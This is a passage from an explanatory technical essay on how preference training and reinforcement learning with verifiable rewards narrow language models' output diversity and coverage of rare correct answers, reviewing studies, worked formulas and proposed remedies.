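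Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same optimum without a separate reward model. It uses the expression for r(y) above, which gives the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities. The β ln Z term cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's, so the developer can put the remaining terms into the Bradley–Terry formula and train directly on the raters' choices. Each step raises the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's. Because the loss depends only on this ratio, it can fall even while both answers become less likely, provided the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor. The probability they lose then goes to answers that no rater compared.

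### What the formula does to a rare answer

Dividing the optimum for one answer by the optimum for another removes Z:

π*(y)/π*(y′) = π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′) × e^((r(y) − r(y′))/β).

Under a KL penalty, an answer to which the reference model gives zero probability stays at zero whatever its reward, while any other answer stays above zero as long as the rewards are finite. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves this and concludes that the KL penalty prevents collapse. The penalty does preserve the support, the set of answers with nonzero probability, but an answer's probability can still fall so low that the model almost never produces it.

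With a weak penalty (a small β), preference training could in principle make a very rare answer the most likely one. An answer with a reference probability of one in a million becomes as likely as one that was nearly certain when e^(d/β) equals a million, which requires a reward advantage of d = 13.8β. At β = 0.1, the required advantage is 1.38, which corresponds to about 80% of raters preferring the rare answer. At β = 0.01, a preference of 53% is enough. At β = 1, all but one rater in a million would have to prefer the rare answer.

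In practice, training probably won't make a very rare answer likely, because the formula describes the end point of perfect training. RLHF learns from answers that the model generates, and a run that draws a million answers has only a 63% chance of drawing a one-in-a-million answer at least once. DPO learns only from the pairs in its dataset. The reward model must also predict how raters would judge a kind of answer that they may never have seen. Training therefore has great difficulty making a rare answer more likely, though it can make one less likely without ever encountering it, by raising the probability of competing answers.

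### When raters disagree

The same formula turns a moderate majority into near unanimity. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove that if a share p of raters prefers one of two answers, the optimally trained model gives that answer a probability proportional to its reference probability times p^(1/β). They report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises p to a power between 10 and 100.

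In one example, 80% of people prefer one answer and 20% prefer the other. If both answers start out equally likely and β is 0.1, the odds in favor of the majority's answer become 4^10, or about a million to one. A user would need about 3 million samples for a 95% chance of seeing the minority's answer. At β = 0.01, the odds are about 10^60 to one, so no practical amount of sampling would be likely to produce the minority's answer.

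Another of their examples is close to Stillman's worry about lost answers. Suppose raters prefer a proof by synthetic geometry 60% of the time and one that uses coordinates 40% of the time. At β = 0.1, the trained model would try coordinates in only about 1.7% of its attempts at a hard problem that only coordinates can solve, even though the raters only slightly preferred the synthetic method on the problems they saw.

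Slocum and colleagues trace the problem to the KL penalty, which uses one coefficient to reward the model both for spreading its probability out and for staying close to the reference model. Their remedy, Soft Preference Learning, sets the two separately, with α for spread and β for closeness. The majority's answer then has a probability proportional to π_ref^(β/α) × p^(1/α), where π_ref is its probability under the reference model and p is the share of raters who prefer it. With α = 1 and two answers that are equally likely under the reference model, an 80/20 split among raters stays 80/20 in the trained model.

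That setting is rarely the best, because disagreement among raters is partly noise. In the preference data Slocum and colleagues used, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and favouring the majority averages out some of their mistakes. Intermediate settings worked best. When α is twice as large as β, the method takes the square root of the odds, so a million to one becomes a thousand to one. A system that draws thousands of samples could then produce the minority's answer, but a chatbot that answers once would still almost never give it. The method also improved a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on hard mathematics problems when the model could make many attempts.

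### Why the training target is narrow

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that under common settings the optimal policy π* is itself narrow, so even perfect training would narrow the model's outputs. When β, the weight on the KL penalty, is low, small differences in reward become large differences in probability. At β = 0.001, a value the paper uses as an example, a reward advantage of 0.01 multiplies the odds by about 22,000. If two answers earn the same reward, training keeps their relative odds the same as in the reference model. A good answer that was a thousand times rarer than an equally good one therefore stays that much rarer, even if β is lowered.

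The proposed remedy follows from the ratio formula. Two answers are equally likely at the optimum when r + β ln π_ref is the same for both, so the method raises the rewards of good but rare answers until this holds. An answer a million times rarer than an equally rewarded rival gets a bonus of 13.8β. In tests on language models and on a model that designs molecules, this increased variety without lowering quality. But the method only helps answers that already have high rewards, so an answer that raters disliked before a crisis would get no bonus.

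Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, attribute mode collapse to the pursuit of reward, which they say the KL penalty restrains. In their analysis, the upward push on each answer equals its current probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the current average reward. Suppose two equally good answers have probabilities of 40% and 20%, and bad answers make up the rest. If good answers earn a reward of 1 and bad ones earn 0, both good answers have an advantage of 0.4, but their pushes are 0.16 and 0.08, so the more probable answer pulls further ahead although it is no better.

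The disagreement with Slocum and colleagues is smaller than it looks. Optimizing for reward concentrates probability on fewer responses. The KL penalty's entropy term, which favors spreading probability across responses, counteracts this only weakly at the usual values of β, the penalty's weight. Raising β would preserve more variety, but also more of the reference model's faults. The method from Slocum and colleagues avoids this trade-off by strengthening only the entropy term.

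In practice, training may produce a model even narrower than π*. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) argue in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* that reinforcement learning favours some high-probability regions of its target and neglects others. A model receives almost no penalty for never giving a particular answer, but a large one for giving an answer that is nearly impossible under the target.

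### Raters prefer familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that people prefer predictable text as well as high-quality text. They tested this on 6,874 pairs of answers from a dataset in which raters had scored correctness and overall helpfulness. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness score. More predictable answers, meaning those to which a base model assigned higher probability, tended to get higher helpfulness scores. The estimated weight on predictability was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero.

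If the reward includes a bonus of α ln π_ref(y) for predictability (this α is unrelated to Slocum's), the optimum contains the reference probability raised to the power 1 + α/β. If one of two equally good answers is a thousand times rarer than the other in the reference model, the ratio stays at a thousand without the bonus but grows to a million when α equals β. The bonus therefore favours answers that were already common over equally good but rarer ones. Tasks such as writing a story or suggesting a plan often have many equally good answers.

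The direction of this bias is better established than its size. The measured weights don't show how strong the effect is in a real system, because the study fitted them to the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. Two equally correct answers can also differ in quality, since the more predictable one may be clearer.

Developers increasingly use models as raters, and these models also tend to give higher ratings to text that is predictable to them. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reports that post-training makes a model's own writing more predictable but barely changes which text it rates highly. If so, a post-trained rater should not be much more biased towards predictable text than its base model.

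### How much variety Olmo 3 lost

The most detailed measurements come from Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* They studied Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers published a copy of the model after every stage of training. All 13 copies in the study have 7 billion parameters and descend from one base model, along three lines:

- **Think** learned to reason at length before answering. Its fine-tuning used about 2.3 million examples from just two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and reinforcement learning with automatic checks followed.
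- **Instruct** answers directly. It started from the fine-tuned Think model and went through another round of fine-tuning on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, then through DPO and the same kind of reinforcement learning.
- **RL-Zero** skipped fine-tuning and DPO. Its six versions went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

The 15 tasks covered summaries, programming, reasoning, following instructions, stories and questions about values. Each model answered every prompt 16 times, at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. The researchers measured semantic diversity by using a program to convert each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then averaging the distances between pairs of answers. For Think, they compared only the final answers, not the reasoning.

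| Line | Change at fine-tuning | Change at DPO | Change at reinforcement learning | Base diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no such stage | no such stage | −7% | 93% |

All changes are shares of the base model's semantic diversity, averaged over the tasks. Think lost nearly everything at fine-tuning, which fits the theory that a model trained on two similar teachers learns their narrow range of answers. Instruct's 38% loss is a net figure, because Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model and its broader examples must have restored some of the variety Think had lost. DPO then removed much of that restored variety, and the two lines ended up about equally narrow.

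On story prompts, Think told more similar stories than the base model, but in more varied words. A measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in Think, while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The effective number of different stories among 16 fell from 6.9 to 2.6. An AI judge preferred Think's stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Some of the largest losses in diversity were on questions about contested values, where both Think and Instruct kept only 22% of the base model's diversity.

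Most versions of RL-Zero learned rather little, which weakens the evidence that it avoids this trade-off. On school mathematics problems, they got between 50% and 61% right on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and over 90% for Think. One version trained on code is an exception. It improved from 1.6% to 66.5% on a set of programming problems, and its answers there were more varied than the base model's. Testing whether this kind of reinforcement learning makes a model unable to solve problems it could solve before would take far more than 16 attempts per problem.

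Sixteen samples are also too few to test Stillman's claim well. An answer with a probability of 1% appears among 16 samples only about 15% of the time, and an answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000 almost never does. The study therefore measures variety among fairly common answers. A model's loss of that variety, whether 62% or zero, doesn't show whether it kept a particular rare answer. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, which is that they can detect that the distribution has narrowed but not which viewpoints have disappeared.

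### Lost errors and lost alternatives

A base model's answers vary partly because many of them are wrong, so training can reduce diversity just by removing errors. To distinguish this from a loss of diversity among correct answers, Karouzos and colleagues used six tasks with checkable answers. They marked each of the 16 answers as right or wrong, then measured diversity among all the answers and among the correct ones. If training only removes errors, the first measure falls and the second stays the same, so a fall in both means the model has lost different ways of being right.

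On the school mathematics problems, diversity among all answers fell from 0.172 in the base model to 0.051 in Think, a drop of 0.121. Among correct answers, it fell from 0.135 to 0.050, a drop of 0.085. Narrowing among correct answers therefore accounts for about 70% of the loss, and the removal of errors accounts for the rest. Karouzos and colleagues attribute 83% of the loss to this narrowing for instructions with checkable requirements, 57% to 64% for mathematics, 38% for one set of programming problems and less than 10% for another. These percentages are rough, because the scores they publish for individual models imply higher shares in some cases, such as about 65% instead of 38% for Think, but the ranking of the tasks is the same either way.

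The base model also had few alternatives to lose. Its correct answers to a school mathematics problem amounted to only 1.7 effectively different answers, compared with 1.3 for Think. The comparison is imperfect because it requires at least two correct answers to a problem, and the base model produces that many mostly on easier problems.

For most of these tasks, training made correct answers easier to reach. With 16 attempts at each geometry problem, the base model solved 50.3% and Think solved 59.7%. Training had the opposite effect on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. With 16 attempts at each question, the base model answered 28.5% correctly at least once, compared with 19.3% for Think and 19.6% for Instruct. Taking a majority vote also made all three models less accurate than a single answer. These questions resemble a changed situation in one respect, which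 is that the answer that comes most readily is wrong. They are a small part of the evidence, but narrowing did the damage there that Stillman's argument predicts.

### Whether generation settings can restore the loss

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at generation time alone cannot restore the lost variety. In their main test, they made the Think model answer without its reasoning by filling in an empty reasoning section. Accuracy dropped by 18 percentage points on the school mathematics problems and by 32 on one set of programming problems, but on most tasks the answers became no more varied. They infer that the narrowing is in the model's weights and that the reasoning format does not cause it.

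That inference is sound for most tasks, but the experiments don't fully support the general conclusion. Removing the reasoning increased diversity on all three summary tasks, from 0.161 to 0.323 in one case, but quality fell sharply, so much of the new variety may have been bad summaries. The study varied the temperature only for the base model, where lowering it from 1.0 to 0.6 reduced semantic diversity by 11% on average, so it did not test whether a higher temperature would help the trained models. *Verbalized Sampling* recovered 66.8% of a base model's diversity in creative writing just by asking the trained model for several answers with their probabilities. Some of the lost variety is evidently still in the weights, though ordinary sampling seldom produces it.

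Measurements of the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step, help explain why ordinary sampling fails. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) defines it as e raised to the average entropy per token and estimates it from 50 outputs per prompt for base and post-trained versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. Post-training reduced the branching factor two- to fivefold overall. At the start of an answer, it sometimes fell from about 12 to 1.2. If those values held for five tokens, the base model would have about 250,000 plausible openings and the trained model two or three.

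Training on demonstrations and preferences makes most alternative tokens improbable before sampling begins, so top-p and top-k have little left to remove. Yang and colleagues found that models trained this way respond less to changes in these settings. The exclusion rates for human text in base models are therefore a poor guide to how much a trained assistant loses through truncation.

Yang and colleagues suspect that post-training mainly steers the model onto narrow paths that the base model already had. When they gave a base model a short assistant-style opening, its branching factor (roughly, the number of plausible next tokens) also fell quickly. Inserting unexpected text temporarily raised it again. This result is relevant to whether describing changed conditions can bring alternatives back.

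Raising the temperature flattens a distribution that training has sharpened. This can work well for a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice answer, but in longer texts it makes useless tokens too likely. Suppose a trained model gives its most likely token a probability of 99.8%, gives a useful alternative 0.1%, and splits the remaining 0.1% evenly among a thousand useless tokens. At a temperature of 2, the useful alternative rises to 1.6%, but the useless tokens together rise to 49%, so about half of all steps would produce nonsense.

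In this example, removing tokens with a probability below 0.0003 before applying the temperature would discard the useless ones, keep the useful alternative and raise its probability to 3.1%. Real distributions rarely separate so neatly, and a good token may be as rare as the bad ones. Slocum and colleagues asked a DPO-trained model for two-sentence stories about a doctor. At the normal temperature, it kept naming the doctor Amelia. At 1.4, the stories varied more, but one broke down into fragments of computer code.

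Soft Preference Learning acts like a temperature applied to complete answers, flattening their probabilities without changing their ranking. At a comparable level of variety, its doctor stories contained far fewer broken words. But developers have to choose the method during training, so a hospital that discovers in a crisis that its assistant is too narrow cannot apply it by changing a setting.

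### When training adds useful variety

Counting all distinct outputs can make a base model look better than it is. Suppose 100 samples from a base model contain 20 good answers of 8 different kinds, while 100 from a trained model contain 90 good answers of 12 kinds. The trained model repeats itself more, but it gives more kinds of good answers. Karouzos and colleagues cite work by Shypula and colleagues, who found that preference-tuned models can be more varied when only high-quality outputs are counted. The effect of preference training also depends on the task. An earlier study by Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF reduced variety in summaries but made no meaningful difference to variety in instruction following.

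Fine-tuning can also widen a model's output distribution. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) divides the rate at which two model answers to the same question match by the rate at which two human answers match. A ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as people do. Before fine-tuning, three of four small models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9 on questions from large public surveys. After fine-tuning on enough real responses, all four were close to 1. On programming problems, where some models started out more varied than human programmers, fine-tuning moved models towards the human level whether they started above or below it.

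Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap between the two matching rates is at most the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's. A model that fits the human answers closely must therefore be about as varied as people. This is good evidence that fine-tuning does not have to narrow a model, and that how varied the model remains depends heavily on the examples.

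However, the guarantee hardly covers rare answers. If people give an answer once in a million times and the model gives it once in a trillion, this adds only about 0.000014 to the KL divergence and almost nothing to the difference in matching rates. The model would pass the test despite being a million times less likely than people to give that answer. Even a perfect fit only reproduces how often people gave each answer when the data was collected. For example, a model that had learned perfectly from policy advice written in 2018 would recommend a national lockdown about as often as advisers did that year.

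## Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers

Training on examples or on raters' choices teaches a model to favour answers that people already give or like. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the rater with an automatic check, which may compare the last line of a mathematics solution with the known result or run a program against tests. An unusual answer that passes gets the same reward as a familiar one, so RLVR seems more likely than other post-training to make a rare good answer common. It does this for some problems, but researchers disagree about how many, and about how many other problems the model becomes unable to solve.

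### One training step

Most of the experiments on this question use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a close variant. For each problem, one step of GRPO works like this:

1. The model generates a group of answers, often eight.
2. The verifier gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong answer a reward of 0.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result is the answer's advantage.
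4. The program adjusts the model so that every token in an answer with a positive advantage becomes more likely and every token in an answer with a negative advantage becomes less likely. A cap limits how far a single step can move the probabilities.

Suppose two of the eight answers are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one an advantage of −0.58. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is 2.65. Training therefore reinforces a correct answer more strongly when correct answers are rare, provided the group contains at least one.

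If all eight answers are wrong, the average reward is zero and so is every advantage. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a problem contributes nothing to the part of the update that depends on rewards. The same is true when all eight answers are right. The model therefore learns from problems it solves some of the time but gets no signal from those it always fails, which are the ones it most needs to learn from.

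### How a rare correct answer disappears

If the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, a group of eight attempts contains no success with probability (1 − p)^8. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, calculates this for several success rates. The last column below extends the calculation to a problem that comes up ten times during training, assuming its success rate stays the same.

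| Success rate per attempt | Groups of 8 with no success | Chance that 10 groups all have none |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 98.4% | 85% |
| 1% | 92.3% | 45% |
| 5% | 66.3% | 1.7% |
| 10% | 43.0% | 0.02% |

In Zhou's account, training on other problems makes a problem's rare correct answer less likely. A group with no success gives no signal, so it does not itself lower that answer's probability. But all problems share the same model weights, and training on the rest keeps making the model more confident in its usual approaches. If those approaches fail on the neglected problem, the probability of its correct answer might fall from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 before training has rewarded it even once. After that, a group of eight will almost never contain it.

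Perfect training under a KL penalty would not cause this loss, because the optimum described in the previous section makes every correct answer, however rare it was, more likely relative to every wrong one. Zhou therefore attributes the loss to the small number of samples in each step.

Training can also make some correct answers less likely. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that a model earns a perfect score whether it always gives the same correct answer or spreads its probability over a hundred correct answers. A reward of 0 or 1 therefore does not favour the more varied model. In theory, adding a KL penalty with a very small weight β makes training favour, among the models with perfect scores, the base model's own distribution with the wrong answers removed.

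A real network can usually only approximate that distribution, and when the penalty is weak, training favours the approximation with the fewest errors. Dymetman's toy example has five possible outputs, three of which are correct. One model stays close to the ideal mix of correct answers but is wrong 7% of the time. A second is wrong only 2% of the time but gives the same correct answer 88% of the time. The second model scores higher in this example once β is below about 0.064. Many developers set β lower than that or leave the penalty out.

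Losing a second method does not lower the model's reward as long as the first one works. The verifier cannot reward a method for being useful later, so training will not preserve one that would become valuable only if conditions changed.

### What trained models stop solving

The best-known evidence comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual problems, allowing up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

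Yue and colleagues also tracked Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, through a GRPO run. They tested it on olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH, the collection that also supplied the training problems, and on MATH500, a separate, easier set. Scores are percentages of problems solved.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
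|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

The first 150 training steps more than doubled the single-attempt score on Omni-MATH while lowering the score at 256 attempts by only 0.8 points. On MATH500, both scores rose. The next 300 steps raised the single-attempt score on Omni-MATH by another 3.2 points but lowered the score at 256 attempts by 4.4 points. A developer who tracked only the single-attempt score would see only improvement.

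The base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, at least once, and a trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, another trained model failed to solve four that its starting model had solved, and solved one that its starting model had not.

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model with 1,024 attempts could get some right by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest AIME problems. The base model had at least one sound solution for five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model had one for four of six. Luck is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a random program rarely passes a set of tests. Raising the trained model's temperature until its output was as unpredictable as the base model's improved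 its results slightly, but the base model still did better.

Yue and colleagues go further and conclude that all the reasoning in the trained models already existed in the base models. They have less direct evidence for this. They took 16 answers from a trained model to each of two AIME problems and found that the base model gave them fairly high probabilities. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) later reported similar evidence from 29 school mathematics problems that a small model solved only after a short RLVR run. The untrained model could solve every one of them within 64 attempts. But correct solutions were not rare before training, since about 23.5% of the untrained model's single attempts at these problems succeeded.

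### Counting gains and losses

Wu and colleagues classified every question separately because the total number solved can stay the same while the questions solved change. In one of their comparisons, the models before and after RLVR each solved 12 questions, but only 10 were the same. They counted a question as gained if only the trained model solved it at least once, and as lost if only the starting model did. Most of the comparisons used between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per question, depending on the task.

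| Trained model | Parameters | Solved by both | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 1.5 billion | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 7 billion | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| Nemotron-1-7B | 7 billion | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Nemotron-1-14B | 14 billion | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus | 14 billion | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

A question with a very low success rate can look lost or gained by chance. If chance alone were responsible, the two counts would be about equal. The imbalance for ProRL-1.5B-v2 is far too large for that, while 16 against 23 could easily be luck. The larger models also lost much less. Because they differ in training as well as size, we can't conclude from the table that size protects them, but results from small models may not apply to the largest ones.

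The ranking reversed most sharply on a puzzle called leg_counting. With one attempt, ProRL solved 28% of the questions and its starting model solved 4%. With 1,024 attempts, ProRL solved only 30% and the starting model solved 40%, so extra attempts added very little to ProRL's score. A deployed system that answers each request once would do much better with ProRL, but one that can sample a thousand times and check the results would do better with the starting model.

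Training does not have to reduce coverage this much, where coverage is the share of problems a model can solve within a given number of attempts. Wu and colleagues trained one mathematics model on the same dataset in two ways, using RLVR with a variant of GRPO and using supervised fine-tuning. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the RLVR version solved 40.8% with one attempt and the fine-tuned version solved 36.0%. With 256 attempts, the RLVR version solved 55.1%, the fine-tuned version 66.9% and the starting model 63.2%. Fine-tuning did not reduce the total solved on any of the six test sets, while RLVR reduced it on four.

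This is compatible with the results for Olmo 3, in which fine-tuning caused the largest loss of variety. A model can give less varied answers and still solve more problems if its training examples contain methods that it lacked. Yue and colleagues likewise found that a model trained on solutions from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts they tried.

### Anchoring problems to the base model

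If Zhou is right about the mechanism, the losses should fall on problems that the base model rarely solves. Zhou defines a "boundary" problem as one with a success rate below 10% but a better than 40% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts, which implies a success rate of at least about 0.2%. In a study of 3,000 problems, Qwen2.5-7B trained with ordinary GRPO failed to solve an average of 654 boundary problems that the base model had solved.

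Zhou proposes a remedy called per-problem base anchoring. Before training on a problem, the program draws eight answers from a frozen copy of the base model. If at least one is correct, GRPO goes ahead as usual. If none is, the program ignores the rewards for that problem and applies only a KL penalty relative to the base model. A problem that the base model solves with 1% probability gets only the KL penalty about 92% of the time.

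Across three training runs, anchoring cut the average number of lost boundary problems from 654 to 91. On Omni-MATH, the score for one attempt rose from 25.1% with ordinary GRPO to 29.0% with anchoring. The score at 256 attempts rose from 68.3% to 73.0%, compared with 69.1% for the base model. Anchoring protected about 70% of the problems. Leaving those problems out of training gave 26.7% for one attempt and 70.5% for 256 in a single run, so part of the benefit seems to come from not training on them.

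A uniform KL penalty on all problems worked less well. In Zhou's single test, it raised the score at 256 attempts to 70.3% but lowered the single-attempt score to 23.8%. Yue and colleagues got a worse result with a weak uniform penalty, which left the single-attempt score about the same but greatly lowered the score at 128 attempts. These results suggest that the penalty doesn't reliably protect answers, even though in theory it preserves all of them.

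Zhou's figures need independent confirmation. They cover one model family and two sets of mathematics problems. Zhou reports 201 lost problems across all difficulty levels, which is impossible if 654 boundary problems were lost from the same set. The scores for the base model and one of the GRPO runs also match those of Yue and colleagues to the decimal on both test sets, although Zhou describes every score as a direct measurement from completed runs. Two separate training runs would be very unlikely to agree so exactly.

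Another experiment supports the idea that accuracy and coverage can rise together. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) combined a small base model with its RLVR-trained version and tested the mixture on 120 AIME problems. At each step, they used the trained model's most likely next token if it differed from the base model's, and otherwise sampled from the base model. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, but the mixture solved 18.4% of problems with one attempt, compared with 10.0% for the base model and 19.3% for the trained one. With 256 attempts, the mixture solved 67.5% and the trained model 61.4%.

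Much of what RLVR adds apparently comes down to a few decisions, including how to begin a response. The trained model nearly always opened with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same raised its score from 10.0% to 13.2%, about a third of the total gain. The mixture runs both models at every step, so it takes more compute per attempt than either model alone, and Zhang and colleagues present it as a way to locate the gain, not as a product. Even so, it indicates that most of the improvement does not require giving up the base model's variety.

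### Training that reaches new solutions

A developer can also supply a correct solution when a group of sampled answers contains none. Cai and colleagues sampled each training problem 256 times to find those at the edge of a model's ability. In each round, they selected 10 problems that the model solved very rarely and 10 that it never solved, and had a stronger model write solutions. They fine-tuned the original model on these solutions and then ran GRPO. Three rounds raised the score at 256 attempts by an average of 9.8 percentage points across five models and three test sets, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points.

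Before this training, the five models together had failed 538 times to solve a test problem within 256 attempts. Training turned 226 of those failures into successes, but the total fell only to 350, so 38 earlier successes must have become failures, 21 of them in the Llama model. The method therefore expanded what the models could solve much more than it shrank it. However, it relied on a teacher that already knew how to solve the problems, and such a teacher may not exist after a sudden change.

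The average loss from ordinary RLVR is small, but results differ widely between models. On MATH500, a Llama model fell from 73.6% to 55.4% at 256 attempts. On the 2025 AIME, a Qwen model rose from 12.2% to 36.7%.

Other researchers think that most experiments stop too soon. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) cites ProRL, a method for much longer training by Liu and colleagues, as the main evidence for this view. ProRL uses a KL penalty but periodically resets the reference model, so the penalty does not permanently tie the model to its starting point. Liu and colleagues found that the trained model learned to solve puzzles that its starting model did badly on. Wu and colleagues confirm this for three tasks, including a graph-colouring puzzle, on which an earlier version of ProRL kept its lead even at the largest number of attempts. ProRL-1.5B-v2 learned to solve 48 new questions, 39 of them outside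 mathematics, but lost the ability to solve more than three times as many old ones, so its results give evidence for both sides.

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, try to reconcile the two findings with a two-stage theory. As in the analysis by Sinha and colleagues, the push on each choice depends on its probability times its advantage. Suppose a model can begin a solution in three ways. A familiar first step has a probability of 49% and leads to a correct answer 60% of the time. A rare one has a probability of 1% and leads to a correct answer 90% of the time. A bad one has the remaining 50% and always fails. The average reward is about 0.30, so the familiar step gets a push of about 0.15 and the rare one only about 0.006. In this first stage, the model chooses the familiar step more and more often, and the range of its solutions narrows.

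Once the familiar step has a probability of 98% and the other two have 1% each, the average reward has risen to almost 0.60. The familiar step is now barely better than average, and its push has shrunk to about 0.003, roughly the same as the rare step's. If the rare step's probability then rises a little more relative to the bad step's, the familiar step becomes worse than average and its probability starts to fall. With enough further training, the rare step becomes the most likely.

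Long training could plausibly find better methods this way, but only if the rare step does better than the familiar one under the training rewards. If both always lead to a correct answer, neither has an advantage once the bad step is gone, and the second stage never begins. This process therefore doesn't favor a method that is equally good now but would be much better after a change. The rare step must also remain probable enough through the first stage for the model to sample it.

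The evidence on training length is mixed. When Wu and colleagues tracked another run on a set of olympiad problems, the number of gained problems fell from 13 at step 30 to 5 at step 300, while the number lost rose from 22 to 61. Those 300 steps might still be part of the first stage. But ProRL training lasted far longer and still ended with a net loss, so there is little sign so far that longer training alone brings lost solutions back.

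Yao and colleagues had more success when they changed the update to train only on answers with a negative advantage, which moves probability from those answers to all the alternatives. On the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, this version solved 66.7% within 256 attempts, compared with 46.7% for both the base model and ordinary GRPO. With one attempt, it scored about the same as GRPO.

### New abilities from old skills

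RLVR can make a model solve new problems without teaching it any new steps. If a problem takes five independent steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, it solves the problem in 0.3^5, or about 0.24%, of attempts. Raising the success rate for each step to 70% raises the overall rate to 0.7^5, or about 17%. The model then needs 17 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success, instead of more than 1,200.

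In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with invented algebraic systems that the models could not have seen. They trained models from three families on single operations only, then tested them on chains of two to five operations. Of the chains that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, 22.6% became reliably solvable, meaning at least one attempt in eight succeeded. The average success rate on these chains was about 60%.

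After 128 failures, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, so Yue and colleagues could fairly say that the training only made existing solutions more likely. Wang and colleagues could reply that a solution is useless if nobody will ever sample it. They would then disagree mostly about what counts as a "new" solution. A person who needs an answer cares whether the model can reach it in practice, and RLVR made more answers reachable on these tasks.

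The training did some harm here too, making the Llama and Gemma models noticeably worse at some single operations they had already mastered. The Qwen models mostly kept their skills. Because the success rates of the steps in a longer task multiply, a step that falls from 90% to 45% halves the success rate of every task that uses it once.

### The mathematics results of 2026

The strongest evidence against a low ceiling comes from much larger models. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) reports that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt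 each. The Xena Project reported in November that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check.

On the same day, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is as hard as the hardest problems in a large class. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, considers the proof's construction completely new.

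A model cannot have copied such a proof from its training data, because nobody had written one. OpenAI's strongest models also undergo extensive post-training, almost certainly including reinforcement learning on checkable problems. It therefore seems unlikely that heavy post-training confines a model to solutions people would find familiar.

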